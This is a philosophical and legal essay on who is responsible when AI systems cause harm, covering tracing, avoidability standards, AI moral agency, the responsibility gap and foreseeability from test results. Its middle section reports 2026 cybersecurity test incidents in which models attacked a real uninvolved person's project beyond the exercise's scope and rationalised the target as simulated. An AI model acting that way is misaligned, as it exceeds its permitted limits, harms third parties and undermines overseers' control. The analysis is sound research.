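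Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, points out that the earlier choice often fails a different test, because the person could not have known where it would lead. A teenager who cultivates a brusque manner can't foresee that he will humiliate an employee twenty years later. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise our view of what people need to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *Truth About Tracing*, reply that the outcome is foreseeable if we describe it generally enough. The teenager can foresee that he will hurt people, even if he can't foresee hurting that particular employee. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that a closer look at the knowledge requirement makes tracing much less problematic. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply works well for drink-driving,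 where even a vague description includes the danger, but it is weaker when the description has to be so general that it would fit almost any choice.

Other philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Matt King holds that recklessness or negligence fully explains the driver's responsibility, as reported in *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016). Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, argues that culpability should not move from one act to a later one, and that it is better to treat the extremely drunk person as having caused a harm by getting drunk. Agule (2016), in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, also resists adding a tracing condition to theories that base responsibility on a person's capacities.

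A clinic that deploys a chatbot without the scaffold it needs is like the drunk driver in one respect. By the time the patient sends the message, it may be too late for anyone at the clinic to prevent the bad reply, because of the clinic's own earlier decision. The clinic therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have intervened that afternoon.

But the driver disabled herself, whereas the clinic chose the conditions in which a tool would be used. A closer comparison is a haulage firm that sends out a lorry with worn brakes. When the lorry can't stop in time, the firm is responsible for having sent it out. The firm does only one thing wrong, and the crash is a consequence of it, so blaming the firm doesn't require carrying culpability over from an earlier act to a later one. Doubts about tracing therefore don't weaken the case against the clinic.

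Another difference is that the driver had normal reflexes until she drank, while the chatbot never had access to the clinic's medical records. Failing to supply an ability is as serious as removing one only if the party had a duty either to supply it or to leave the system switched off. A clinic that offers patients advice about medicines plausibly has such a duty, but a developer who sold the same model for drafting emails plausibly does not.

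The cases also differ in what the people involved knew. Everyone knows what alcohol does to drivers, but the clinic may have seen only the 96% score, without being told that the test prompts contained full histories. If it had no reason to suspect a problem, Vargas's difficulty applies, and its decision to offer the chatbot was not blameworthy. That reasoning does not cover a decision to *keep* offering the chatbot once the clinic's own records show a success rate of about 55%.

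### Three standards for "could have"

Anyone who wants to blame the clinic, or defend it, has to choose the conditions under which the system's performance counts as what it "could have" done. There are three main candidates:

- *Best elicited performance*: the harm was avoidable if the system reliably avoids it under the best conditions that anyone has found.
- *Actual performance in deployment*: the harm was avoidable if the system reliably avoids it under the conditions in which people were using it.
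- *Performance under reasonable conditions*: the harm was avoidable if the system reliably avoids it under conditions that people could reasonably have expected, or that some party could reasonably have been expected to provide.

Two more invented chatbots help test these standards. The "shanty" chatbot flags 20% of dangerous drug combinations under every sensible prompt that anyone has tried. Two years after an accident, a researcher discovers that it flags 95% if the prompt opens with a verse of a sea shanty. The "short-reply" chatbot writes a warning in 90% of dangerous cases, always at the end of its reply. The clinic that deployed it limits replies to forty words to fit a phone screen, which cuts off the warning. The chatbot still has the ability to warn patients, but the clinic's word limit masks that ability.

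| Standard | Original clinic case | Shanty chatbot | Short-reply chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best elicited performance | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Actual performance in deployment | Not avoidable | Not avoidable | Not avoidable |
| Performance under reasonable conditions | Avoidable if someone should have supplied the history | Not avoidable | Avoidable |

**Best elicited performance.** The shanty chatbot is the best objection to this standard. The clinic had the opportunity to add the verse only in the sense that nothing stopped it, just as nothing stops a person who doesn't know a safe's combination from entering it. Under this standard, a harm that looked unavoidable when it happened would also count as avoidable two years later, because of a discovery that nobody at the clinic could have used.

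A defender can reply by counting only the prompts that people knew about at the time. This deals with the shanty, but the standard still ignores how much work the prompts take. Getting the best known results might require a pharmacist to type in every patient's history, which would defeat the purpose of a chatbot for a small clinic.

The defender might add that strict blame gives companies a reason to search for better prompts. The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued more generally in 1930 that blame and punishment exist to change people's motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, critics object that blame is a response to what a particular person did wrong, and that a theory that justifies blame only by its good effects could sometimes justify blaming people known to be innocent. If society wants companies to search harder, it can require them to do so and blame those that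 don't.

Ability can be measured by actual performance in deployment, which relies on records of what happened rather than guesses about what might have happened. On vague messages, the original chatbot succeeded 25% of the time, so under this standard it could not reliably have avoided the harm. But the standard also lets a deployer escape blame by making its system worse. The forty-word limit cuts the short-reply chatbot's success rate to almost zero, so the clinic would escape blame because of the limit.

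To blame the clinic for setting the limit, as we blame the driver for drinking, we have to ask how the chatbot would have performed without the limit and whether the clinic should have set it. Those are questions about reasonable conditions, so blaming the clinic in this way can't be a defense of actual performance as the standard for blame. Actual performance is still the right measure of how much danger patients were in.

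The standard of **performance under reasonable conditions** gives the most sensible results in all three cases. Nobody could reasonably have expected the clinic to try a sea shanty, but the second clinic could easily have left room for the warning.

In the original case, the answer depends on what the integrator or the clinic should have provided. Suppose it was reasonable to provide the short form, which half of the patients who write vague messages would complete. The chatbot's success rates of 90% with a full list of medicines and 25% without one would then have given such a patient a 57.5% chance of a warning:

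0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 25% = 57.5%

This is more than double the patient's actual 25% chance, but well short of reliable avoidance. A link to the clinic's medical records would have raised the chance to about 90%, if the records were complete and worked as well as a full message. The case against the clinic is therefore much stronger if it was reasonable to expect the link, and not only the form.

The best objection is that the word "reasonable" makes the test circular, because saying that the clinic could reasonably have been expected to provide a form is very close to saying that it is blameworthy for not providing one. This is partly true, but the test is no worse in this respect than those the law already uses. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, excuses people who gave in to a threat that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The clinic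 test also separates a question of fact from a question of value, since an evaluator can measure how much the form helps the chatbot, and other people can then argue about whether the improvement was worth the trouble.

Premise 2 would fail even with a sound standard of avoidability. Suppose a clinic does everything anyone could reasonably ask, and its chatbot warns patients in 999 of 1,000 dangerous cases. In the remaining case it gives no warning, and a patient is hurt. The harm was avoidable by all three standards, yet the clinic may have done nothing wrong. When a skilled golfer misses an easy putt, we can say that she failed to use her ability. If the chatbot is not a moral agent, there may be no one in the clinic's case who failed in that way.

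Matt King goes further. He argues that negligent people, who often never think about the risk they create, resemble people who are merely inadvertent, and that this suggests they are not responsible for the resulting harm. If he is right, a manager who never wondered how patients would phrase their questions is not to blame, even if the form would have been cheap. This is hard to accept, because wondering about such things is part of her job. If she had seen the 55% figure and carried on anyway, King's argument would not help her, because she could not claim that she had never thought about the risk.

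## Whether an AI system can itself be responsible

A manager is at least the kind of being that can be negligent. Whether a chatbot is depends on what responsible agency requires.

The philosopher P.F. Strawson distinguished two ways of escaping blame, which Gary Watson later named excuses and exemptions. People have an excuse when they can be blamed in general but not for this particular injury, for example because it was an accident. They are exempt when nobody can reasonably demand better conduct of them at all, as with a very young child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson thought that we regard exempt beings as things "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". In the clinic case, "the patient never mentioned the blood thinner" is an excuse for the chatbot, while "it's only software" is a claim that the chatbot is exempt and so needs no excuse.

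Under most theories, a responsible agent must control its conduct, be somewhat aware of what it is doing, and be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Some theories also require that its motives be its own, or that it be conscious. Tests can provide evidence about awareness and sensitivity to reasons, because an evaluator can change the facts of a scenario and see whether the system's conduct changes. No existing test score can show that a system is conscious, and whether its motives are its own depends on how it came to have them.

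### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The most influential account of sensitivity to reasons is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It starts from Frankfurt's example of Jones, who could not have voted otherwise but seems responsible for his vote. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires only *guidance control*, which people have when they steer their own conduct, even if they could not have done otherwise. This weakens Porter and colleagues' argument that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, a lack of alternatives does not by itself exempt a chatbot from responsibility.

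Guidance control requires that an action come from the agent's own mechanism and that the mechanism respond to reasons. The "mechanism" is the process that actually produced the action. Because of the device in his brain, Jones himself could not have responded to a good reason to vote differently, but the ordinary deliberation that produced his vote could have.

Responding to reasons means recognising them (*receptivity*) and acting on them (*reactivity*). Requiring a response to every sufficient reason would excuse every wrongdoer, but requiring a response to just one would be too weak, since that response could be arbitrary. Fischer and Ravizza imagine someone who would refuse to pay $1,000 for a basketball ticket but would pay $2,000. They therefore require an understandable pattern of recognition that includes some moral reasons. They require much less for action, arguing that a mechanism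 that would react to one incentive to do otherwise can react to any.

Several critics reject this difference in standards because they think it gives the wrong result for a woman who would leave her house only under threat of death. By Fischer and Ravizza's argument, her reaction to the threat proves that she could also go out to buy milk.

A high score on moral questions is weak evidence about either part. Suppose an evaluator asks the clinic's model whether a pharmacist should find out what else a customer takes before recommending a painkiller. The model would almost certainly say yes, and it would get an excellent score on a hundred questions like this. But each question states the consideration that the model would have to notice for itself in a real conversation. The test also doesn't measure reactivity, because the model only has to answer the questions, not act on its answers.

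The score also comes from a different process than the one that produced the reply to the patient. Someone could argue that the mechanism was the same because the same parameters produced both. Fischer and Ravizza give no precise rule for telling mechanisms apart, so this may be right, but the test would still measure only whether the model recognises reasons. A low score would be more informative, since a model that can't recognise a reason when asked about it directly is unlikely to act on it during a task.

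### What models said and what they did

Two investigations in 2026 compared models' statements about harm with their conduct. Both followed incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data.

The first incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world harm. This was a test, not a commercial deployment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release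 models were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

In AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the notes also said not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

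Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. These were also tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. During its run, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When the researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so at only 1% of its steps.

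Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with added information, to see what would stop the models.

| Model | Added information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that its surroundings were real | No clear change in conduct |
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that the target was real | Always dropped its original plan, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
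| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged with the target in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |
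| Claude Opus 4.7 | An instruction that access was prohibited | Engaged in 0% |

Opus 4.7's results form a fairly understandable pattern. It usually said that the company was real and that it had permission to proceed, so more evidence that the company was real gave it no new reason to stop, while a notice refusing permission gave it one. Mythos 5 is more like the person buying the basketball ticket. A reminder is just as good a reason to stop three steps later, yet the model stopped less than half as often. Mythos 5 would meet Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, because some reasons did stop it. It is much less clear that its recognition of reasons during a task was regular enough.

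### Weakness of will, a mistake, or no agency

These results may mean that Mythos 5 recognised a moral reason and ignored it, as a weak-willed person might. The gap between its answers and its conduct fits this reading, but a direct question about harm raises an issue that may not have come up during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may have failed to recognise the reason, although models do not always write out everything that influences them.

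Another reading is that Mythos 5 believed that its target was simulated. A sincere and reasonable mistake like this would excuse a person, but models' justifications for the belief were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a legitimate exercise would never authorise an attack on an uninvolved person, so this person must be part of the exercise. The moral premise is sound and would be marked correct on a test of moral questions, but the model used it to infer that the target was simulated when it should have used it to decide against the attack.

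A person who reasoned like this would have a weak excuse, because ignorance excuses much less when it is the person's own fault. Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It still found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The replays are also limited as evidence for this reading in particular, because they really were simulations, so a model that said so was correct.

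The system may not have been an agent that could be weak-willed or mistaken. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy but whose goals and limits come from people. The term does not imply that the system has humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. They point out that people see intentions even in moving triangles, and are much more tempted to do so when a system uses fluent language. On this reading, the "motivated reasoning" that Järviniemi and colleagues diagnose in Mythos 5 is a pattern in text. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows a task to continue.

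Evidence from inside a model does not settle whether an AI system can be responsible. Anthropic examined answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool's output showed consistent signs of rationalisation in 4% of those answers. But Anthropic concedes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe what the text was doing.

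The no-agency reading explains well why a reminder has less effect after a few steps, since by then the model has more of its own recent activity to continue. But the reading must also allow for some sensitivity to reasons, because Opus 4.7 stopped when it received information that it had no permission. An agentic tool, as Freire and colleagues describe it, could have that much control and still not be open to blame.

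Good conduct is also ambiguous evidence of whether a system responds to moral reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5 held back, it mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so its restraint is poor evidence that it responds to moral reasons. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were being tested, which may explain some of their restraint.

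### Denying responsibility and allowing degrees of it

People who deny that current systems can be blamed don't need to dispute these findings. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own, which depends on its history. Susan Wolf argues that a person whose values result from a traumatic childhood may be responsible only in a superficial sense, because deeper responsibility requires the ability to form one's values in the light of what is true and good. A developer shapes both a model's goals and how it judges them. Most adults can question and change the values they grew up with, even though they didn't choose their upbringing. A deployed model can criticise its values in a conversation, but its parameters usually stay the same afterwards.

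Strawson held that blame is a response to another person's ill will or indifference. If a model has no attitude towards the people it affects, resenting it is misplaced, however badly it behaves. This seems a better reason to exempt current systems from blame than their inability to act otherwise. The exemption would need reconsidering if there were good evidence that a model cared about people or held them in contempt, but polite or hostile text is weak evidence of either.

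Other accounts set weaker conditions for responsibility. J.J.C. Smart held that to call someone responsible is to say that they would have refrained if given a motive to. Opus 4.7 arguably meets this condition, since a prohibition stopped it. Critics such as R. Jay Wallace reply that Smart's account leaves out the attitudes that make blame more than a way of influencing behaviour.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a formal definition that is meant to apply to current systems. It belongs to a family of definitions with the same outline. An agent that performs an action is responsible for an outcome if:

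1. the agent had control over the action;
2. the action caused the outcome;
3. the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by doing something else.

Beckers assumes that the control condition holds whenever an AI system's action results from the correct operation of its program. Beckers also revises the "necessary element" definition of causation that Porter and colleagues use. An account of causation has to handle cases such as two assassins shooting a victim through the heart at the same instant. Neither could have prevented the death, but both are clearly responsible for it.

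The third condition is circular because it mentions responsibility. Beckers replaces it with a requirement that the agent should, by its own estimates, make the outcome as unlikely as it can and, if possible, also minimise the probability that its own action causes the outcome. Suppose the clinic's chatbot assigns a 3% probability to bleeding if it recommends the painkiller at once and 1% if it first asks about other medicines. If it recommends the painkiller at once and this causes the patient to bleed, it is responsible by this definition. Since responsibility seems to come in degrees, Beckers also generalises the definition to a degree of responsibility. A similar measure by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner reflects how far the agent fell short of minimising the probability of the outcome. In this example, the shortfall is two percentage points.

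Using the agent's own probabilities causes a problem in a case like Mythos 5's. Anthropic's researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. Even 1% is enough for responsibility if stopping would have carried no risk. But a measure based on the size of the shortfall would make the model less responsible the more it convinced itself that the target wasn't real. Using probabilities that fit the evidence instead would avoid this, much as courts ask what a reasonable person would have realised.

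Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. The definition is therefore compatible with the view that no current system is blameworthy. It can be used to identify when a system chose a riskier action than necessary, but it assumes the kind of control that people who deny AI responsibility think is missing.

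### The responsibility gap

If AI systems are not responsible, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for those actions, although the machine cannot be held responsible instead.

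Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The more autonomous the aircraft, the less fair it seems to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it. Blaming the aircraft makes no sense because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

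Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that all engineered things sometimes fail. They argued that people can be responsible for setting an acceptable failure rate and building something that meets it. If a failure falls within a rate that was reasonable to accept, there may be nobody to blame. This reasoning applies to the clinic whose chatbot gives a warning in 999 of 1,000 dangerous cases. Sven Nyholm argued in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that robots usually act under the supervision of people who set their goals and can stop or alter them, and that those people are responsible.

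These replies answer much of Matthias's argument. Someone who can't predict a machine's particular actions may still know that it is unpredictable, and can decide not to use it or to limit what it can do. The replies are less convincing when no one person could have known enough to make that decision, as when a developer knows how a model was tested, a clinic knows its patients, and neither tells the other. But that gap arises because knowledge is divided among people, which could also happen with an ordinary drug or machine.

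### When "the model did it"

In the AISI incident, a model acted with striking independence, but people had also made mistakes. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set the tasks up incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also said it had not been clear before the incident that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions not to deceive people. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the AISI incident and those at AI companies had a lack of monitoring in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

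The companies' incidents had other human causes. Anthropic called its own incidents a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. It believes these incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Even if the model bears some responsibility, that need not reduce anyone else's. The two assassins are each fully responsible for the same death, so responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up. AISI would still have had a duty to watch Mythos 5 if the model were a moral agent, just as a school has a duty to supervise pupils who are old enough to know better. If it is not one, it can't take on any of the blame, and people have to manage it as they would any other dangerous equipment.

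A model's independence can also matter because testers may have an excuse if the model behaved in a way that no reasonable tester would have expected. That excuse depends on what the testers could have known and done, so it would apply equally if a faulty valve had caused the harm. After the incidents of 2026, a developer or tester can no longer claim that nobody had reason to expect such behaviour. In the clinic, even a complete theory of machine responsibility would not settle who should have asked patients about their other medicines, and the chatbot has no money to compensate the patient.

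## What test results show about what a developer could foresee

A developer's own test results are usually the best evidence for or against its claim that nobody could have expected a harm. A developer has *actual knowledge* of a danger if its staff knew about it, and *constructive knowledge* if they did not know but would have found out by taking reasonable care. Some dangers would not have shown up in any reasonable test.

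Suppose that before the clinic's model went on sale, an engineer tested it on 200 short messages like the ones patients send, and only 110 of the replies included a warning about the danger. The developer would have known about the problem. If nobody ran this test, the developer didn't know but should have, because short messages are common and the test is easy to run. Now suppose the model fails only when a patient misspells one brand name in a particular way, which happens once in five million conversations. The developer would need about 15 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing that failure, and no reasonable developer would run so many.

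A danger can move from one category to another. Once a hospital reports the misspelling, the developer knows about it. If researchers publish a quick way to find such faults, developers who ignore the method should have known about the faults it would have found.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how broadly we describe it. American negligence law generally asks whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not its exact details. The question here is whether the developer could foresee patients leaving out other medicines and coming to harm, rather than this particular patient and painkiller. But "AI can be dangerous" is too broad a description, because it would make every harm foreseeable.

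### Finding a danger and failing to find one

If testers get a model to produce a working recipe for a poison even once, the developer knows that the model can do it and that someone else may get the recipe too. A hundred later failures would suggest only that the recipe is hard to get.

A test that finds no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence of what a developer could foresee than a test that finds one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes capability evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities", meaning that better elicitation could reveal more. A developer that has published this caveat can't later claim that finding nothing in its tests convinced it the model was incapable of harm. It can still claim that it tested as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect, so the records of how it tested matter as much as the results.

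### What 1,000 clean tests rule out

Statistics put a number on how weak a clean result can be. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and an evaluator runs n independent tests that resemble actual use. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

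(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

For 1,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.3%, or roughly 3,000 failures in a million uses.

| Clean tests | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates of the failure rate, which may be zero. But a system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

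The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each and the failures cluster on a few of them, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did in Kelly and colleagues' tests, the results provide little more information than 100 tests would, and the limit is close to 3%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Testing a model on a thousand prompts with full medical histories sets no limit on how often it fails when patients write one line.

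OpenAI has tried to estimate failure rates from realistic conversations. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took users' anonymised conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the last reply. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its policy on harassment. At that rate, there would be 466 violations in a million outputs, before any filter removes them, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs would have a 63% chance of containing none.

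A developer with such an estimate can foresee that violations will happen, but not who will receive them. This difference matters in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No test before release could have identified this shooter, so the argument is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI should have foreseen this attack, but a weaker one to the charge that it should have expected some users to plan violence and tested how the model would respond to them.

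### How much testing is reasonable

More tests would always reveal more, so the law needs some way to say when a developer may stop. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Juries seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but it helps to show what "reasonable" testing might mean.

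Suppose chatbots built on the clinic's model hold 40,000 conversations a year about dangerous drug combinations and give no warning in 45% of them, or 18,000. If one in every 1,000 missed warnings leads to a serious injury that a warning would have prevented, and each injury costs $50,000, the missed warnings cause 18 injuries and cost $900,000 a year.

Testing 200 short messages costs $20,000, at $100 a message for pharmacists to write and mark them. Training the model to ask about other medicines costs another $130,000 and raises the share of conversations with a warning from 55% to 75%. Missed warnings fall to 10,000 and injuries to ten. Spending $150,000 would prevent $400,000 of harm in the first year alone, so by Hand's formula the developer was negligent not to do it.

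This version uses hindsight, because the developer could not have known about the 45% before running the test. But it would pay for the training only if the test revealed a problem. If q is the probability that it assigned to the problem beforehand, testing was worthwhile when

q × $400,000 > $20,000 + q × $130,000

This holds whenever q is above about 7%. A developer that had tested only full histories could hardly have been 93% sure that short messages would be fine. The developer also didn't need 200 messages to detect the fault, because at a failure rate of 45%, ten messages would have shown at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

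Suppose the developer also considers searching for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. To have a 95% chance of finding one example, it would need to test about 30,000 messages, which would cost $3 million. The fault would cause four missed warnings a year and about $200 of expected harm, so nobody could call the developer negligent for not looking. If each failure instead carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 billion, the expected harm would be $4 million a year, and the search would probably be worth $3 million. This difference in expected harm is a reason to demand much more testing for harmful capabilities, such as help with weapons, than for ordinary mistakes.

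The formula has well-known weaknesses. It puts a price on injuries, and it treats money saved by the developer as equal to money lost by patients. Its inputs are also uncertain, and the developer usually has the best information about them.

### A high score as defence and as accusation

The developer can use its 96% score to argue that the model works when people use it properly. This is a good defence if the developer told its customers what proper use required and they could reasonably do it. The patient's lawyer can use the same score to argue that a safer design was available. The model could already identify dangerous combinations, so the product only needed a way to collect the patient's list of medicines.

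Both arguments, like blame, depend on whether someone could reasonably have supplied the test conditions. If nobody could, those conditions were neither the proper use the developer claims nor the practical design the lawyer claims.

A high overall score can also hide the weakness that causes an accident. On one part of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.6%, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. Yet the newer model asked for missing information much less often, and OpenAI listed "poorer context-seeking when information may be missing" among its main weaknesses. The failure in the clinic was almost the same. A developer that publishes such a finding has foreseen the danger, but it has also given its customers a chance to deal with it.

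Improvements to a model can also be evidence that a safer design was possible. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's published scores below are the share of responses that complied with its policies in deliberately difficult conversations.

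| Test | 15 August model | 3 October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August model, so it did not know the 27.3% figure until it ran them on that model later. It already knew about the general danger at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, named emotional dependency and distress as concerns that were hard to measure, partly because such conversations seemed to be rare. Whether OpenAI should have built the tests sooner is a question about constructive knowledge.

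The October scores are strong evidence that a safer model was possible by October, but weaker evidence that one was possible in August, because the experts' work may have taken many months. American courts also limit the use of later safety measures as evidence, to avoid discouraging repairs. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use them to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that this limit does not apply to strict product liability.

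### Negligence and defective design

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Strict product liability depends instead on whether the product was defective, so a company can be liable even if it was careful. The rules below are California's, as Matthew and Maria Raine state them in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI.

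| Claim | What the court asks | Most relevant evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the developer take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm? | Tests it ran, and tests it should have run |
| Design defect, by consumer expectations | Was the product as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use? | Results under ordinary users' conditions |
| Design defect, by risks and benefits | Did the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits? | Results for the actual design and for safer alternatives |
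| Failure to warn | Did the developer warn of dangers that were known or knowable at the time? | Its own findings and published research |

So none of these claims requires actual knowledge. Showing that competitors skipped the same tests doesn't help a developer much either. In a 1932 case about tugboats caught in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

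In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is the right framework for AI agents at all. Hawthorne supposes that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk, in which case some people will be hurt even though everyone was careful. One example is the patient who gets no warning from a chatbot that gives warnings in 999 of 1,000 dangerous cases. Strict liability may not help that patient either, because a court could find the chatbot safe enough and therefore not defective.

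### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him instructions. Much of their case concerns what OpenAI tested and knew.

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, almost entirely with single messages. The plaintiffs infer this from the GPT-5 system card. They say GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-message tests and 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. They allege that OpenAI designed the product for long conversations, tested it on isolated questions, and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

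OpenAI says that it designed the conversation tests to be more challenging and expected lower scores, so the 26.5-point drop between the two figures combines the effects of longer conversations and harder cases. It also tested the latest version of GPT-4o, which may differ from the one Adam used. The system card came out four months after his death, so the 73.5% score does not prove that OpenAI knew of the weakness while he was alive.

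The figure is better evidence of what OpenAI should have known. At a failure rate of 26.5%, ten independent conversations of this kind would have had about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. Running them would have cost very little, so the question is whether a reasonable developer would have thought to write them. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before a Google event. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

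On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which says that safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The plaintiffs call this an admission of knowledge, but OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. If it learned this before April 2025, it had actual knowledge of the danger while Adam was using the product. Otherwise, the plaintiffs have to show that it should have known.

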